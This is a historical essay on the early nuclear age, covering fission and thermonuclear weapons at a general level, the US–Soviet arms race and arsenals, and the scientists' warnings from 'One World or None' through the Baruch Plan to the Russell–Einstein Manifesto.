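# The early nuclear age as a claimed turning point for humanity

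## The bomb, the arms race and the people who gave the warning

The early nuclear age ran from the first atomic explosion, in July 1945, to the early 1960s. The United States and the Soviet Union, wartime allies who soon became rivals, built thousands of bombs that could each destroy a city. Many of the scientists who had made the first bombs, along with philosophers and some officials, concluded that the people then alive would determine whether humanity had a future. In the language of later philosophy, they thought they were living in a decisive period, a time when people's actions have an unusually large and lasting effect on humanity's whole future. The nuclear war they feared did not come. People still disagree about whether the warnings were wrong, whether they were right and war was avoided by luck, or whether they were right and helped prevent it. The disagreement depends on some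 physics, a few dates and the size of the arsenals.

### How the weapons work

Ordinary explosives release energy by rearranging atoms into new molecules. Weight for weight, nuclear weapons release millions of times more, and it comes from the nucleus, the dense core of the atom. The earliest type, the atomic or fission bomb, splits heavy nuclei. When a neutron (an uncharged particle) strikes a nucleus of uranium-235 or plutonium-239, the nucleus breaks into fragments and releases more neutrons, which can split further nuclei. In a small or thinly spread piece of metal, most of the neutrons escape and the reaction dies out, but in a piece that is large or dense enough, each round of splitting is bigger than the last.

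A bomb has to bring the metal into that state suddenly. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Basic Nuclear Physics and Weapons Effects* describes two ways to do this. One is to fire a piece of the metal down a tube into another piece, and the other is to squeeze a single piece with high explosives until it is dense enough. Dozens of rounds of splitting then follow in about a millionth of a second. The Hiroshima bomb used the first method, and the Nagasaki bomb used the second.

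A bomb's yield is the energy it releases, measured in tons of the explosive TNT. A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT, and a megaton is the energy of a million. In *Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War Volume I*, Pittock, Ackerman and colleagues put the yield of the Hiroshima bomb at 15 kilotons, give or take 3.

Fission bombs have a practical limit of some hundreds of kilotons, because a designer can pack only so much fissile metal into one device without it reacting too early. The thermonuclear weapon, or hydrogen bomb, avoids this limit by using a fission bomb to set off a separate second stage. X-rays from the first explosion carry energy to the second stage, where heavy forms of hydrogen join together (fusion) and give off fast neutrons, which set off a great deal of further fission. To make a bigger bomb, the designer adds more fuel to the second stage.

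The area a bomb destroys grows more slowly than its yield. According to U.S. Department of Defense figures, a 10-kiloton explosion does severe damage out to about half a mile. A one-megaton explosion releases a hundred times the energy but does severe damage only to slightly beyond two miles, which is about four times the radius and sixteen times the area. A blast spreads through a volume of air, so its reach grows roughly with the cube root of its energy. By the same rule, a bomb "a thousand times as powerful" as the one at Hiroshima would flatten roughly a hundred times the area. The increase is still enormous. A 1945-type fission bomb could wreck the middle of a large city and leave suburbs standing, while a one-megaton bomb does light damage more than 12 miles out, and on a clear day its heat can start fires and burn skin over great distances.

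Fallout is the radioactive dust that comes down after a nuclear explosion. Where it lands depends largely on the height of the burst. If the fireball stays clear of the ground, the debris rises, circles the hemisphere for months and comes down thinly, after most of its radioactivity has decayed. If the fireball touches the ground, it draws up soil, thousands of tons even for a one-kiloton explosion, which falls back around the site and downwind as dust that stays hazardous for weeks. Fallout gave people far from any target, in countries not involved in the conflict, reason to fear nuclear war and even nuclear tests.

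### From Trinity to the test ban

On 16 July 1945 scientists of the Manhattan Project, the American-led wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, set off the first one in the New Mexico desert in a test code-named Trinity. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August, the only times nuclear weapons have been used in war. Estimates of the dead in the two cities by the end of that year range from about 110,000 to 210,000.

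The American monopoly ended after four years, when the Soviet Union tested a fission bomb in August 1949. About six months later, President Harry Truman ordered the development of the hydrogen bomb, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The first full test of the two-stage design, "Mike", took place on a Pacific atoll on 1 November 1952 and yielded 10.4 megatons, roughly 700 times the Hiroshima bomb. Mike was the size of a building, and no aircraft could have carried it. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a device that drew part of its energy from fusion. Vaynman and Williams (2005) write that by that year both countries had hydrogen bombs roughly 1,000 times as powerful as fission weapons. That ratio fits the largest American designs much better than the Soviet device, which yielded about 400 kilotons. The Soviet Union tested a two-stage bomb in 1955.

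The American Castle Bravo test of 1 March 1954 did more than any other to bring the hydrogen bomb to public notice. Carr (2015) writes in *Thermonuclear Explosions* that it "ran away" to 15 megatons. It was the largest explosion the United States has ever made, and its fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The United Nations dates the rise of international concern over fallout to these years. Testing continued, and in 1961 the Soviet Union exploded the largest bomb ever, which Carr puts at 55 megatons.

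In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully flew an intercontinental ballistic missile, a rocket that can carry a warhead from one continent to another in about half an hour. Bombers took hours, and fighters could shoot at them on the way, but neither side had a working defence against missiles. The early missile forces were still small. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* lists 6 missiles for the United States in 1959 and 213 in 1962.

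From 16 to 28 October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union confronted each other over Soviet missiles in Cuba, until the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev agreed to withdraw them. Norris (2012), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, reports general agreement that the world has never come closer to nuclear war. On 5 August 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty which, according to the U.S. National Archives' *Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It took effect on 10 October. Underground tests remained legal, and the United States and the Soviet Union continued them.

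### The arsenals

The American government kept its warhead totals secret for most of the Cold War. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* declassified the totals up to 1961 and the stockpile's combined yield year by year. The department's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024) gives the totals from 1962 onwards. Soviet numbers are outside estimates. The 1955 estimate below comes from the Atomic Archive's *Nuclear Warhead Stockpiles*, and the 1962 estimate comes from Kristensen and Norris's *Cuban Missile Crisis*.

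| Year | US warheads | Combined US yield (megatons) | Soviet warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 1955 | 2,422 | 2,880 | about 200 |
| 1962 | 25,540 | 12,825 | about 3,350 |

The hydrogen bomb increased the total yield of the American stockpile much faster than the number of warheads. Between 1954 and 1955 the number of warheads rose by about two-fifths, while their combined yield rose more than eightfold, from 339 megatons to 2,880. Yield peaked in 1960 at about 20,500 megatons and then fell, but the number of warheads kept rising until 1967, when it peaked at 31,255 (Norris 2013, *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*).

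These totals exaggerate what either side could have fired at the other's homeland. Most American warheads in 1962 were short-range battlefield weapons. Kristensen and Norris estimate that at the height of the Cuban crisis the United States had about 3,500 weapons ready to use on command and the Soviet Union perhaps 300 to 500. Norris counts only about 42 Soviet missiles that could reach the United States from Soviet soil, plus 160 bombers that would have had to get through American and Canadian air defences. The United States was far ahead, but a few dozen hydrogen bombs on its cities would still have been an unprecedented catastrophe.

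The arms race continued after the test ban. In *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*, Kristensen and Norris (2013) estimate that the world's stockpile peaked in the mid-1980s at more than 70,000 warheads. It has since fallen to about 12,187, according to Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), with some 2,100 of those on high alert, ready for use at short notice.

### Deterrence and the first strike

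The official purpose of these forces was deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate. The threat works only if enough weapons would survive the enemy's first attack to make the retaliation terrible. Strategists therefore worried about the disarming first strike, which aims to destroy the other side's nuclear weapons before it can fire them. (More loosely, "first strike" can mean any attack that opens a nuclear war.) If one country could carry out a disarming strike, its rival would have little to threaten with, and in a crisis would be under pressure to fire before losing its weapons. The stronger country, knowing this, would also have a reason not to wait, so the situation would be dangerous even if neither government wanted a war.

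Fear of a disarming strike can lead a country to keep more nuclear weapons and leave itself less time to decide whether to fire them. Ivan Oelrich described this pattern in 2007, using Russia as his example, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Revisiting One World or None*, an introduction to a 1946 book by atomic scientists. A country that expects such a strike keeps thousands of weapons in the hope that scores will survive. It may also adopt a policy of launching on warning, which means firing when its sensors report an attack, before any warhead has landed. Under that policy, a faulty sensor could start a war.

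Deterrence also set no obvious limit on the size of the arsenal, since nobody could prove how many weapons were enough. In 1956 and 1957 Lieutenant General James Gavin told a congressional committee that the US Army alone needed 151,000. Norris regards all such totals as arbitrary and calls deterrence "elastic enough to cover everything". This criticism concerns how officials defended their budgets and doesn't settle whether the threat of retaliation prevented a war.

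### The people and their organisations

Several of those who gave the warning had helped bring about the bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist, conceived of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933. In 1939 he persuaded Albert Einstein to sign a letter alerting President Franklin Roosevelt that a bomb might be possible. Szilard went on to work for the Manhattan Project in Chicago. Einstein had no part in the project, and after 1945 he campaigned for world government as the remedy for the nuclear threat. J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, that designed the bomb. He advised against a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb in 1949, and the government revoked his security clearance in 1954. Niels Bohr, a Danish physicist, was a consultant at Los Alamos. In 1944 he tried and failed to persuade Roosevelt and Winston Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the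 bomb before it was ready.

Bertrand Russell, the British philosopher and logician, came to the cause from outside the project. In the late 1940s he had firmly defended Western policy in the Cold War. McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest* traces his return to protest to the response to "Man's Peril", a BBC radio talk about the hydrogen bomb that he gave on 23 December 1954. On 9 July 1955 he released the Russell–Einstein Manifesto, an appeal by eminent scientists about the danger of nuclear war. Einstein had signed it in the last days of his life.

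Manhattan Project veterans formed the Federation of Atomic Scientists just after the war, and the Federation of American Scientists grew out of it. Their first chairman, William Higinbotham, feared the group would scatter as its members went back to their universities, and he opened a wider federation to scientists of every field. Some colleagues objected because they thought this would dilute their special standing. The wider federation's first publication, *One World or None* (1946), was a one-dollar paperback with essays by Einstein, Bohr, Oppenheimer, Szilard and others. It sold 100,000 copies.

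The magazine *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* began in Chicago in 1945. The *Bulletin*'s *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) credits the magazine's founding to Einstein, Oppenheimer and University of Chicago scientists. Eugene Rabinowitch, a Russian-born chemist from the Chicago branch of the Manhattan Project, did much of the work. He co-founded the magazine and edited it for most of the years until his death in 1973. In 1947 the *Bulletin* introduced the Doomsday Clock, on which midnight stands for catastrophe. Its board has moved the hands many times, and in January 2026 set them at 85 seconds to midnight, the closest yet.

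The Pugwash conferences answered the manifesto's call for scientists to meet and assess the danger. They are named after the village in Nova Scotia where the industrialist Cyrus Eaton hosted the first one in 1957. The twenty-two participants, including seven Americans and three Soviets, did not represent their governments. According to McMaster University, the working groups covered radiation hazards, the control of nuclear weapons and the social responsibilities of scientists. Pugwash shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with one of its founders, Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left the Manhattan Project before the bomb was finished.

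The people who gave the warning could speak with authority about what a bomb would do to a city and how soon another country could build one, but their training in physics gave them no special insight into how governments with such bombs would behave. Three readings of their warning now compete. The false-alarm reading holds that the warnings greatly overstated either how likely a nuclear war was or how bad it would have been. The danger-averted reading holds that the danger was real and that human choices, which the warnings helped to prompt, got the world through it. The continuing-risk reading holds that the danger was real, that nobody ever removed it, and that it recurs every year that nuclear arsenals exist.

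## The argument of 1945–1946 that the world must unite or be destroyed

The warning first appeared in public as an argument for world government. The slogan "One World or None" appeared in print twelve days after Hiroshima, in the heading of The Nation's *Atom Bomb* (1945), and the Federation of American Scientists used it as the title of its 1946 paperback. Supporters argued that other countries would soon make atomic bombs, because there was no secret to keep from them, and that no defence could keep the bombs away from cities. Once the American monopoly ended, rivals would race to arm and would eventually use the bombs, since sovereign states sooner or later go to war. Only an authority above nations, in control of the weapons, could prevent this, and governments had to create it before the race began.

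The destruction these writers feared was not yet human extinction. In *Control of Atomic Bomb*, a reprint of his November 1945 *Atlantic Monthly* article, Einstein thought an atomic war might kill two-thirds of humanity but leave enough people and books to restore civilisation. (According to Time's *Einstein on Politics*, the journalist Raymond Swing ghost-wrote the article.) In *The Atomic Bomb*, Russell (1945) expected the survivors to live in small farming communities, as in the Dark Ages.

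### No secret and no defence

In *One World or None*, the physicists Frederick Seitz and Hans Bethe addressed the hope that the United States could keep the bomb to itself. According to Time's review of the book, *World War III Preview*, they thought almost any industrial nation could start producing bombs in about five years without stealing anything. Some Americans replied that no other country could afford it. Einstein answered that a country needed materials, skilled people and a decision to use them, and that Americans were too inclined to measure things by their cost.

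A stronger objection was that the technical experience behind the American bomb might be too great for anyone else to reproduce. Officials took this seriously, and in March 1946 a group advising the State Department would say only that the position would change profoundly in five to twenty years. The Soviet test of 1949 supports the forecast that the American monopoly would not last, but it is weaker evidence that stolen secrets were unnecessary, because Soviet spies had supplied details of the American design.

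Louis Ridenour, an expert on radar, argued that even elaborate precautions would let a good proportion of the bombs through, and that a few would be enough. Another contributor, the Manhattan Project physicist Philip Morrison, described the effects of a single bomb on New York. The book put the dead from one explosion above Gramercy Park, in Manhattan, at 300,000. General Henry Arnold, head of the US Army Air Forces, calculated that with atomic bombs his aircraft could have done all their damage to Japan in one day, using bombs worth $200 million. Oppenheimer added that much more destructive bombs were possible. Edward Condon, the physicist who ran the National Bureau of Standards, pointed out that an attacker might not need aircraft, since a bomb could sit under the counter of a sweet shop until the day of the attack. He thought that guarding against this would turn the United States into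 a police state.

This part of the argument has held up well. Ivan Oelrich, in his introduction for the Federation of American Scientists, credits Ridenour with foreseeing how hard missile defence would be. But a country that cannot stop a bomb on its way can still be safe if nobody dares to attack it, and the scientists gave that possibility little weight.

### From an arms race to war

Harold Urey, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist from the Manhattan Project, predicted in the book that the bomb would make governments fearful and secretive. Oelrich thinks he was right. Einstein described how this fear would reinforce itself. If the United States kept its secret without giving a convincing reason, countries without the bomb would grow suspicious, relations would worsen, and war would become more likely.

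The argument relied most on its next claim, which had the least support. Einstein wrote that wars are inevitable "as long as there are sovereign nations possessing great power." He said that he was not predicting when war would come, and that it had been just as inevitable before the bomb. In January 1946, according to Teaching Social Studies' *Albert Einstein and the Problem of War*, he called preventing war a virtual impossibility while states kept independent armaments.

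Sovereign states had often gone to war, but in most of those wars at least one government had expected to come out ahead. If two countries can each destroy the other's cities, and neither can prevent it, then neither gains by starting a war. The lack of a defence, which the scientists cited to show how terrible an atomic war would be, is also a reason for governments to avoid one. A few American strategists were already making this argument in 1946. To conclude that nuclear war is inevitable because sovereign states will keep the bomb, one must therefore also assume that deterrence will eventually fail.

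Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan for controlling the bomb, stated a premise of this argument in June 1946 when he told the United Nations, "The terror created by weapons has never stopped man from employing them" (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946). But in the war that had just ended, the main powers in Europe had large stocks of poison gas and did not use them on each other's armies or cities, partly because they feared retaliation.

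The scientists had better reasons for doubting deterrence than Baruch's generalisation. By Oelrich's account, none of them foresaw a long standoff between two superpowers. They imagined several nuclear-armed countries in shifting alliances, as in Europe before 1914, with leaders who thought of atomic weapons as just bigger bombs. Deterrence is weaker in that world, partly because the victim of one of Condon's hidden bombs might not know whom to punish. Even between two powers, deterrence could fail if one feared a disarming strike or a leader misjudged the situation. The scientists could defend the claim that sovereign states with atomic bombs would run a continuing risk of war, which is alarming but much weaker than the claim that war is certain.

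In *Time for Union of the Free*, Urey (1948) still maintained that only world government could prevent war. Since the Soviet Union would not join one, he proposed a federal union of democracies strong enough to outweigh it. He relied on deterrence to keep the peace between them. With two great unions side by side, he wrote, "the weaker of the two could hardly attack", and the stronger would not need to, so some years of peace might follow. He did not have much confidence in this argument, and allowed that the chance of his plan leading to war might be better than even.

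### The authority, and the deadline

Einstein wanted the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain to hand all their armed forces to a world government. To ease Soviet distrust, the United States and Britain, which knew how to make the bomb, would invite the Soviet Union to write the first draft of the constitution. Smaller nations could join or stay out. The new government could intervene wherever a minority was oppressing a majority, and Einstein named Argentina and Spain as examples. He acknowledged that a minority ruled the Soviet Union too, but he did not consider this a threat to peace or a reason to delay. Critics could fairly ask why the rule applied to Spain and not to the Soviet Union. Einstein said he feared a tyrannical world government but feared another war more.

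Other scientists made their own versions of the argument. Szilard proposed that an international body of scientists should monitor armaments. At Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site that produced uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, four scientists wrote to 154 leaders in science, culture and politics, mostly American and British, to ask how a world government might begin. More than 100 replied, according to Inkstick, an online magazine. The four scientists argued that a confederation like the new United Nations could not keep the peace, because its members kept their armies and the right to declare war.

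The American monopoly made the matter urgent, even though war might have been decades away. While only the United States had the bomb, only one government had to be persuaded to give up its stockpile. Once a second country had it, each would have to disarm while trusting the other not to have hidden any bombs, which are easy to hide. In later terminology, the scientists feared lock-in, an early choice whose outcome later generations find very hard to change. Seitz and Bethe estimated that the world had about five years. Einstein wrote in 1946, "Mankind's destiny is being decided today, now, this moment" (quoted in *The Natural Business of a Scientist*, Drueding's 2004 history of the scientists' movement).

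The short deadline made the remedy less plausible, because governments that had fought two world wars over territory and power were unlikely to give up their armies in five years. In a statement drafted for the Chicago scientists and quoted in Wittner's *Einstein's Postwar Campaign to Save the World from Nuclear Destruction*, Rabinowitch, the editor of the *Bulletin*, accepted that world government would probably not arrive before the arms race became acutely dangerous. He called for international controls on atomic energy in the meantime. The movement increasingly worked toward this narrower aim, which was American policy for a few months in 1946.

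### Owning the dangerous parts

In January 1946 the American Secretary of State appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, to study the control of atomic energy. The committee recruited five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power authority. Oppenheimer was the only physicist among them. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) set out their plan and became famous as the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

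The consultants first considered a treaty banning atomic bombs, enforced by inspectors, and unanimously concluded that it would fail. Making fuel for peaceful reactors and making explosive for bombs involve mostly the same steps. If nations did this work themselves, an inspector who found a uranium mine or a plutonium reactor would have to work out what its owners intended. One uranium enrichment plant might need 300 inspectors. They would have to know as much as the people they were watching, and few able scientists would want such a dreary job. Each country would also suspect the others of cheating, which would give it a motive to cheat first.

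Their solution was to take the dangerous activities out of national control. An international Atomic Development Authority would own and run uranium mines, enrichment plants, the reactors that make plutonium, and all research on atomic explosives. Nations could keep the safer work, such as small research reactors and the use of radioactive materials in medicine. They could also run some power stations on "denatured" fuel, which contained a substance that would make it useless for bombs until someone removed it by a difficult process. Inspectors would no longer have to judge a country's intentions, because any national uranium mine, whatever its purpose, would be a "red light". The scheme depended on the physical fact that nobody could start producing bomb material without uranium, which limited the number of places the Authority had to watch. Doing its own research would also enable the Authority's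 staff to recognise new ways of making a bomb.

A country could still seize the plants on its territory, and the consultants admitted that an international guard could do little to stop it. They proposed spreading the plants and stockpiles among nations, so that if one country seized its share, others would have similar facilities and could respond. In the last resort, the plan relied on the threat that others would arm too. This was a kind of deterrence in which nobody had yet built the weapons, and it would have given governments months of warning, rather than the minutes they had once missiles were introduced.

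Under the plan, the United States would have given up its atomic monopoly in stages. The consultants did not say when it should stop making bombs. Acheson's committee estimated that the information needed just to discuss the plan might shorten another country's five-year effort to build a bomb by as much as a year.

### Baruch's terms and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose Baruch to present the plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, writes that Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for a report he had not written. In his speech on 14 June 1946, Baruch kept the international authority and most of its powers, and added two demands.

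Baruch added two demands to the consultants' plan. The consultants had designed a warning system and left the response to governments, but Baruch wanted the treaty to fix penalties in advance for offences such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the Authority's plants. He also insisted that no veto should shield a country that broke the atomic agreement. Under the United Nations Charter, the Security Council could impose penalties only if all five great powers agreed, so any of them could block penalties against itself. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only when the whole system was working.

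Baruch argued that an unenforceable law would reassure nobody, and that a country which seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months, leaving no time for long debate. But punishing a great power would in practice have meant going to war with it, and countries willing to do that would hardly need the Security Council's permission. The clause removing the veto therefore added little to the plan's security, while it gave the Soviet Union, which was usually outvoted in the United Nations, a strong reason to refuse. Some delegates privately called the clause "unrealistic", according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*.

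Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, replied on 19 June by proposing a treaty to ban the production and use of atomic weapons. Countries would destroy their stocks within three months. The press report *Russian Views on Atomic Energy* adds that they would also pass laws within six months to punish violators among their own citizens. A committee would study how to make sure everyone complied. *Soviet's Proposal*, another report from that summer, quotes a Dr van Kleffens, who objected that thirty countries had signed a ban on gas and germ warfare in 1925 and the major states had gone on developing such weapons anyway.

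The main disagreement was over who should take the first risk. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would destroy its bombs before anyone had agreed how to check on the Soviet Union. Under Baruch's, the Soviet Union would admit foreign managers and inspectors and give up its chance of a bomb, while the United States kept its own bombs until the final stage. In July Gromyko rejected the American proposals both as a whole and in part, which suggests that he would have rejected them even without the veto clause.

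On 31 December 1946 the Commission approved a report based largely on the American plan, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council. In its third report, in May 1948, the Commission admitted a stalemate. The talks stopped in November 1949, three months after the first Soviet test, and the weapons remained under national control.

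### Whether a deal was ever available

If no agreement was possible, then the people of 1946 did not have the choice that the scientists thought they had. The Soviet evidence suggests that agreement was unlikely. Joseph Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, in its account of documents from Stalin's papers, notes that Gromyko said some forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up the bomb. Neither fact is conclusive alone, because the United States was also making bombs while it negotiated, and Gromyko was recalling events from decades before.

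The documents show some movement in the Soviet position. In October 1946 Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a scientist advising the Soviet delegation, complained that his country's position was weak because it seemed to oppose any checking. A few weeks later Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. But he and his foreign minister also wanted to deny the United States any political benefit from its atomic monopoly, and a reasonable-sounding counter-offer served that purpose whether or not they meant it. The proposal also relied on inspection alone, which the American consultants had already ruled out.

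Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, find that the US administration had lost whatever hope it had by mid-1946, about when Baruch made his speech. They call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that there were more than enough causes to produce it. Wu blames American negotiators for relying too much on a technical plan and paying too little attention to what the Soviet Union needed. Better diplomacy might have produced a friendlier exchange or a modest agreement on inspection, but it probably could not have produced international ownership of Soviet uranium mines, since Stalin wanted his own bomb and the US Senate would not accept disclosures without safeguards.

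### Russell's case for compulsion

Russell had predicted the failure before anyone had made a formal proposal. He was writing his article on 9 August 1945, and noted partway through that a second bomb had fallen, on Nagasaki. He wanted an international authority with all the world's uranium, the sole power to make atomic bombs and enough troops to protect them, but he dismissed the idea as Utopian because neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would consent.

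Russell then described a course he thought less desirable, but better than the ruin of civilised life. The United States could use its temporary superiority to insist that every other country either disarm or enter a close military alliance with it, sharing military secrets. If "one or two wars" were necessary, they would be brief and end in American victory, and a new league under American leadership could then keep the peace. The Soviet Union was the only country strong enough to refuse, so the threat was in effect aimed at it. Russell feared that respect for international justice would stop the United States from doing this. The editors of his papers see in the article the main outline of his international policy for the next few years.

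If nuclear war between sovereign states is certain, and each year of delay makes it worse, then a short, early war fought by the only country with the bomb looks like the lesser evil. Urey recognized this implication in *The United Nations and the Bomb*, a discussion held just after Gromyko's speech. He named an immediate attack as one of three possible courses, along with doing nothing, which he thought most likely. By 1948 he had ruled out an attack, writing that it would be disastrous for the United States, Western Europe and Russia, and that Americans could not carry it out without losing much of their freedom. The Dish's *Einstein Writes* (2008) quotes Einstein considering a milder course in 1947. He was willing to found a world government without Russia if necessary, though he expected that forbidding members to leave would risk civil war.

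Russell's confidence that a war would be brief was also misplaced. The United States had only a handful of atomic bombs in 1946, and the Soviet army dominated Eastern Europe. Even after winning, the Americans would have had to police a vast and hostile country indefinitely to keep it from building a bomb in secret. The proposal also depended, more than any other of the time, on the belief that war was inevitable. If deterrence had even a fair chance of working, Russell was recommending a serious risk of immediate war to prevent a war that might never happen.

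## The hydrogen bomb and the claim that war could end the human race

In 1945 Russell and Einstein feared a war that would wreck civilisation and leave survivors farming among the ruins. Ten years later both signed a statement that a war might kill everyone. In *A Fireball in the Marshall Islands*, Torres (2023) dates the change to 1954 and finds almost no references to human extinction by nuclear weapons before that year and a great many immediately after it.

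A few people warned before 1954 that war could end the human race. The French writer Albert Camus wrote of "collective suicide" two days after Hiroshima (Bousquet 2024, *Nuclear existentialism*). In 1950 Szilard explained on American radio how a hydrogen bomb cased in cobalt could spread enough radioactivity to kill everybody, but nobody had built such a weapon. In 1954 the public learned that a bomb the United States had exploded could poison people a hundred miles away.

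### Castle Bravo

The bomb that the United States exploded at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954 yielded 15 megatons, though its designers had expected about 6. The details of the error are still classified, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014), but physicists usually trace it to lithium-7, which made up most of the lithium in the fuel. The designers had treated lithium-7 as inert, but in the explosion it broke up and produced tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses readily.

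The device stood on an islet in a coral reef, so the fireball touched the ground. The National Security Archive's *Castle BRAVO at 70* reports that it vaporised some ten million tons of sand, coral and water. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, the debris fell on 7,000 square miles, an area slightly smaller than Wales. American officials blamed the fallout on a change in the wind. A 2013 US government report instead found that the explosion had dumped its debris nearby, as a volcano does.

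Heavy fallout reached Rongelap, an inhabited atoll 110 miles away, and the Americans took two days to evacuate it. In all, they moved more than 200 Marshall Islanders and 28 American servicemen. A Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, was 14 miles outside the US Navy's danger zone, which the Navy had drawn to keep spies out rather than for health reasons. Later research put the dose to the 23 crewmen at about 290 roentgens, more than seventy times the limit for the American atomic agency's staff. The radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September of a liver disease that the radiation may have made worse.

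The United States would not disclose what the dust contained. Pugwash's *Revisiting the Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (2014) describes how Joseph Rotblat, by then a physicist in London, collaborated with the Japanese physicist Yasushi Nishiwaki and deduced the bomb's design from the dust. Rotblat concluded that the bomb had three stages: fission, fusion and then much more fission. Fallout consists mainly of fragments of split nuclei, so the last stage explained why there was so much of it. In Physics Today's *The Early Days of Pugwash*, Rotblat recalls passing this finding to Russell, whom he had met on a BBC television programme that April.

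### "Man's Peril"

The BBC had wanted to broadcast Russell alongside a journalist and the runner Roger Bannister, to present the views of three generations. Russell replied that he planned a solemn appeal against "universal suicide", and that the BBC could easily find some other old man for its stunt. He got the slot after the nine o'clock news to himself, and between six and seven million people listened.

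Russell (1954), in *Man's Peril*, said that the loss of London, New York and Moscow would be "one of the minor disasters" of a war with hydrogen bombs, since the world might recover from it in a few centuries. He considered radioactive dust the greater danger. He said that a bomb could now be 25,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and that the best authorities were unanimous that a war with such weapons was "quite likely to put an end to the human race".

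The authorities Russell quoted support this less than he implied. Two were retired air marshals, Sir John Slessor and Sir Philip Joubert, who knew about bombing but had no special knowledge of radiation. Both thought the hydrogen bomb might keep the peace. Lord Adrian, the president of the Royal Society, did warn that repeated explosions could produce radioactivity that "no one can tolerate or escape", but he was a nerve physiologist. Russell himself said a few sentences later that the experts thought the worst results possible but would not call them certain, and unanimous agreement that something is possible is much weaker evidence than unanimous agreement that it is likely.

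### The Manifesto

Russell softened the talk when he turned it into a statement for eminent scientists to sign. *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955) changed "quite likely" to "might quite possibly" and the figure of 25,000 to 2,500. The lower figure was consistent with the American physicist Ralph Lapp's earlier point that yields above about 50 megatons offered little gain. Russell also cut his claim that the animals would die too. The Manifesto ended with "the risk of universal death", where the broadcast had ended by offering listeners a choice between a new paradise and universal death.

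Einstein agreed to sign on 11 April 1955, a week before he died. Russell heard of the death from the pilot of a flight to Paris, assumed that the plan had collapsed, and then found Einstein's letter waiting at his hotel. Russell had proposed fifteen other signatories. According to McMaster University's *I am gladly willing to sign your excellent statement*, only five signed, and Bohr, Urey and Lord Adrian were among those who did not. Russell later approached others, and eleven people signed in total: Max Born, Percy Bridgman, Einstein, Leopold Infeld, Frédéric Joliot-Curie, Hermann Muller, Linus Pauling, Cecil Powell, Rotblat, Russell and Hideki Yukawa.

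Russell wanted signatories from both sides of the Cold War. Joliot-Curie, a member of the French Communist Party, and Infeld, who worked in Poland, signed, but nobody from the Soviet Union or China did. In the same month, eighteen Nobel laureates issued a similar appeal, the Mainau Declaration. It eventually gathered 52 signatures (Blitz 2000, *Russell, Einstein and the Philosophy of Non-Absolute Pacifism*), but it had no Communist signatories and attracted less attention.

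The Manifesto argues that a war with many hydrogen bombs might end the human race. Governments could promise in peacetime not to use such bombs, but once a war began each side would hurry to make them, because a side that had them would defeat one that did not. The Manifesto concludes that banning the bomb would not remove the danger, so humanity had to renounce war itself. Russell still welcomed a ban as a first step, since it would reduce tension and the fear of a surprise attack.

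A ban on nuclear weapons might have been more useful than Russell acknowledged. Countries that had really dismantled their bombs would need months or years to rebuild them, and a war might end in that time. It is also unclear which kinds of war he wanted governments to renounce. He asked readers whether mankind would renounce war, but the resolution at the end of the Manifesto concerned only a "future world war", and Joliot-Curie insisted on a footnote limiting the renunciation to war "as a means of settling differences between States". The United States had just fought for three years in Korea without using the bomb, so a war involving a nuclear power did not always become a nuclear war.

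The choice Russell posed between ending war and ending the human race also left out deterrence. The superpowers relied on it and avoided fighting each other directly for the rest of the Cold War, though their success might have owed a good deal to luck.

Russell had overestimated a new weapon before. In 1936 he opposed war with Germany partly because he expected bombing and poison gas to destroy civilisation within days. In 1941 he admitted that he had exaggerated what bombers could do and underestimated the evil of Nazi rule. In 1955 he had much better evidence, including the measured effects of a test.

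### What extinction would mean

Jason Dawsey, in the National WWII Museum's *Standing against "Universal Death"*, points out that Russell addressed governments and gave ordinary readers little to do. The German philosopher Günther Anders wrote for those readers in *Reflections on the H Bomb* (1956). He divided history into three periods. In the first, people knew that all men are mortal. In the second, the Nazi extermination camps showed that all men can be exterminated. In the third, the hydrogen bomb made it possible to exterminate mankind as a whole.

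Anders thought that this changed what death meant. A person who dies ordinarily leaves behind others who remember them and carry on what they cared about. If everyone died, he argued, nobody would remember anything, and the past would be as though it had never happened. In *The Question of the Bomb* (1958), the American writer Irving Kristol attacked the common assumption that such an end would make people "more dead", writing that those killed in earlier wars are quite dead already.

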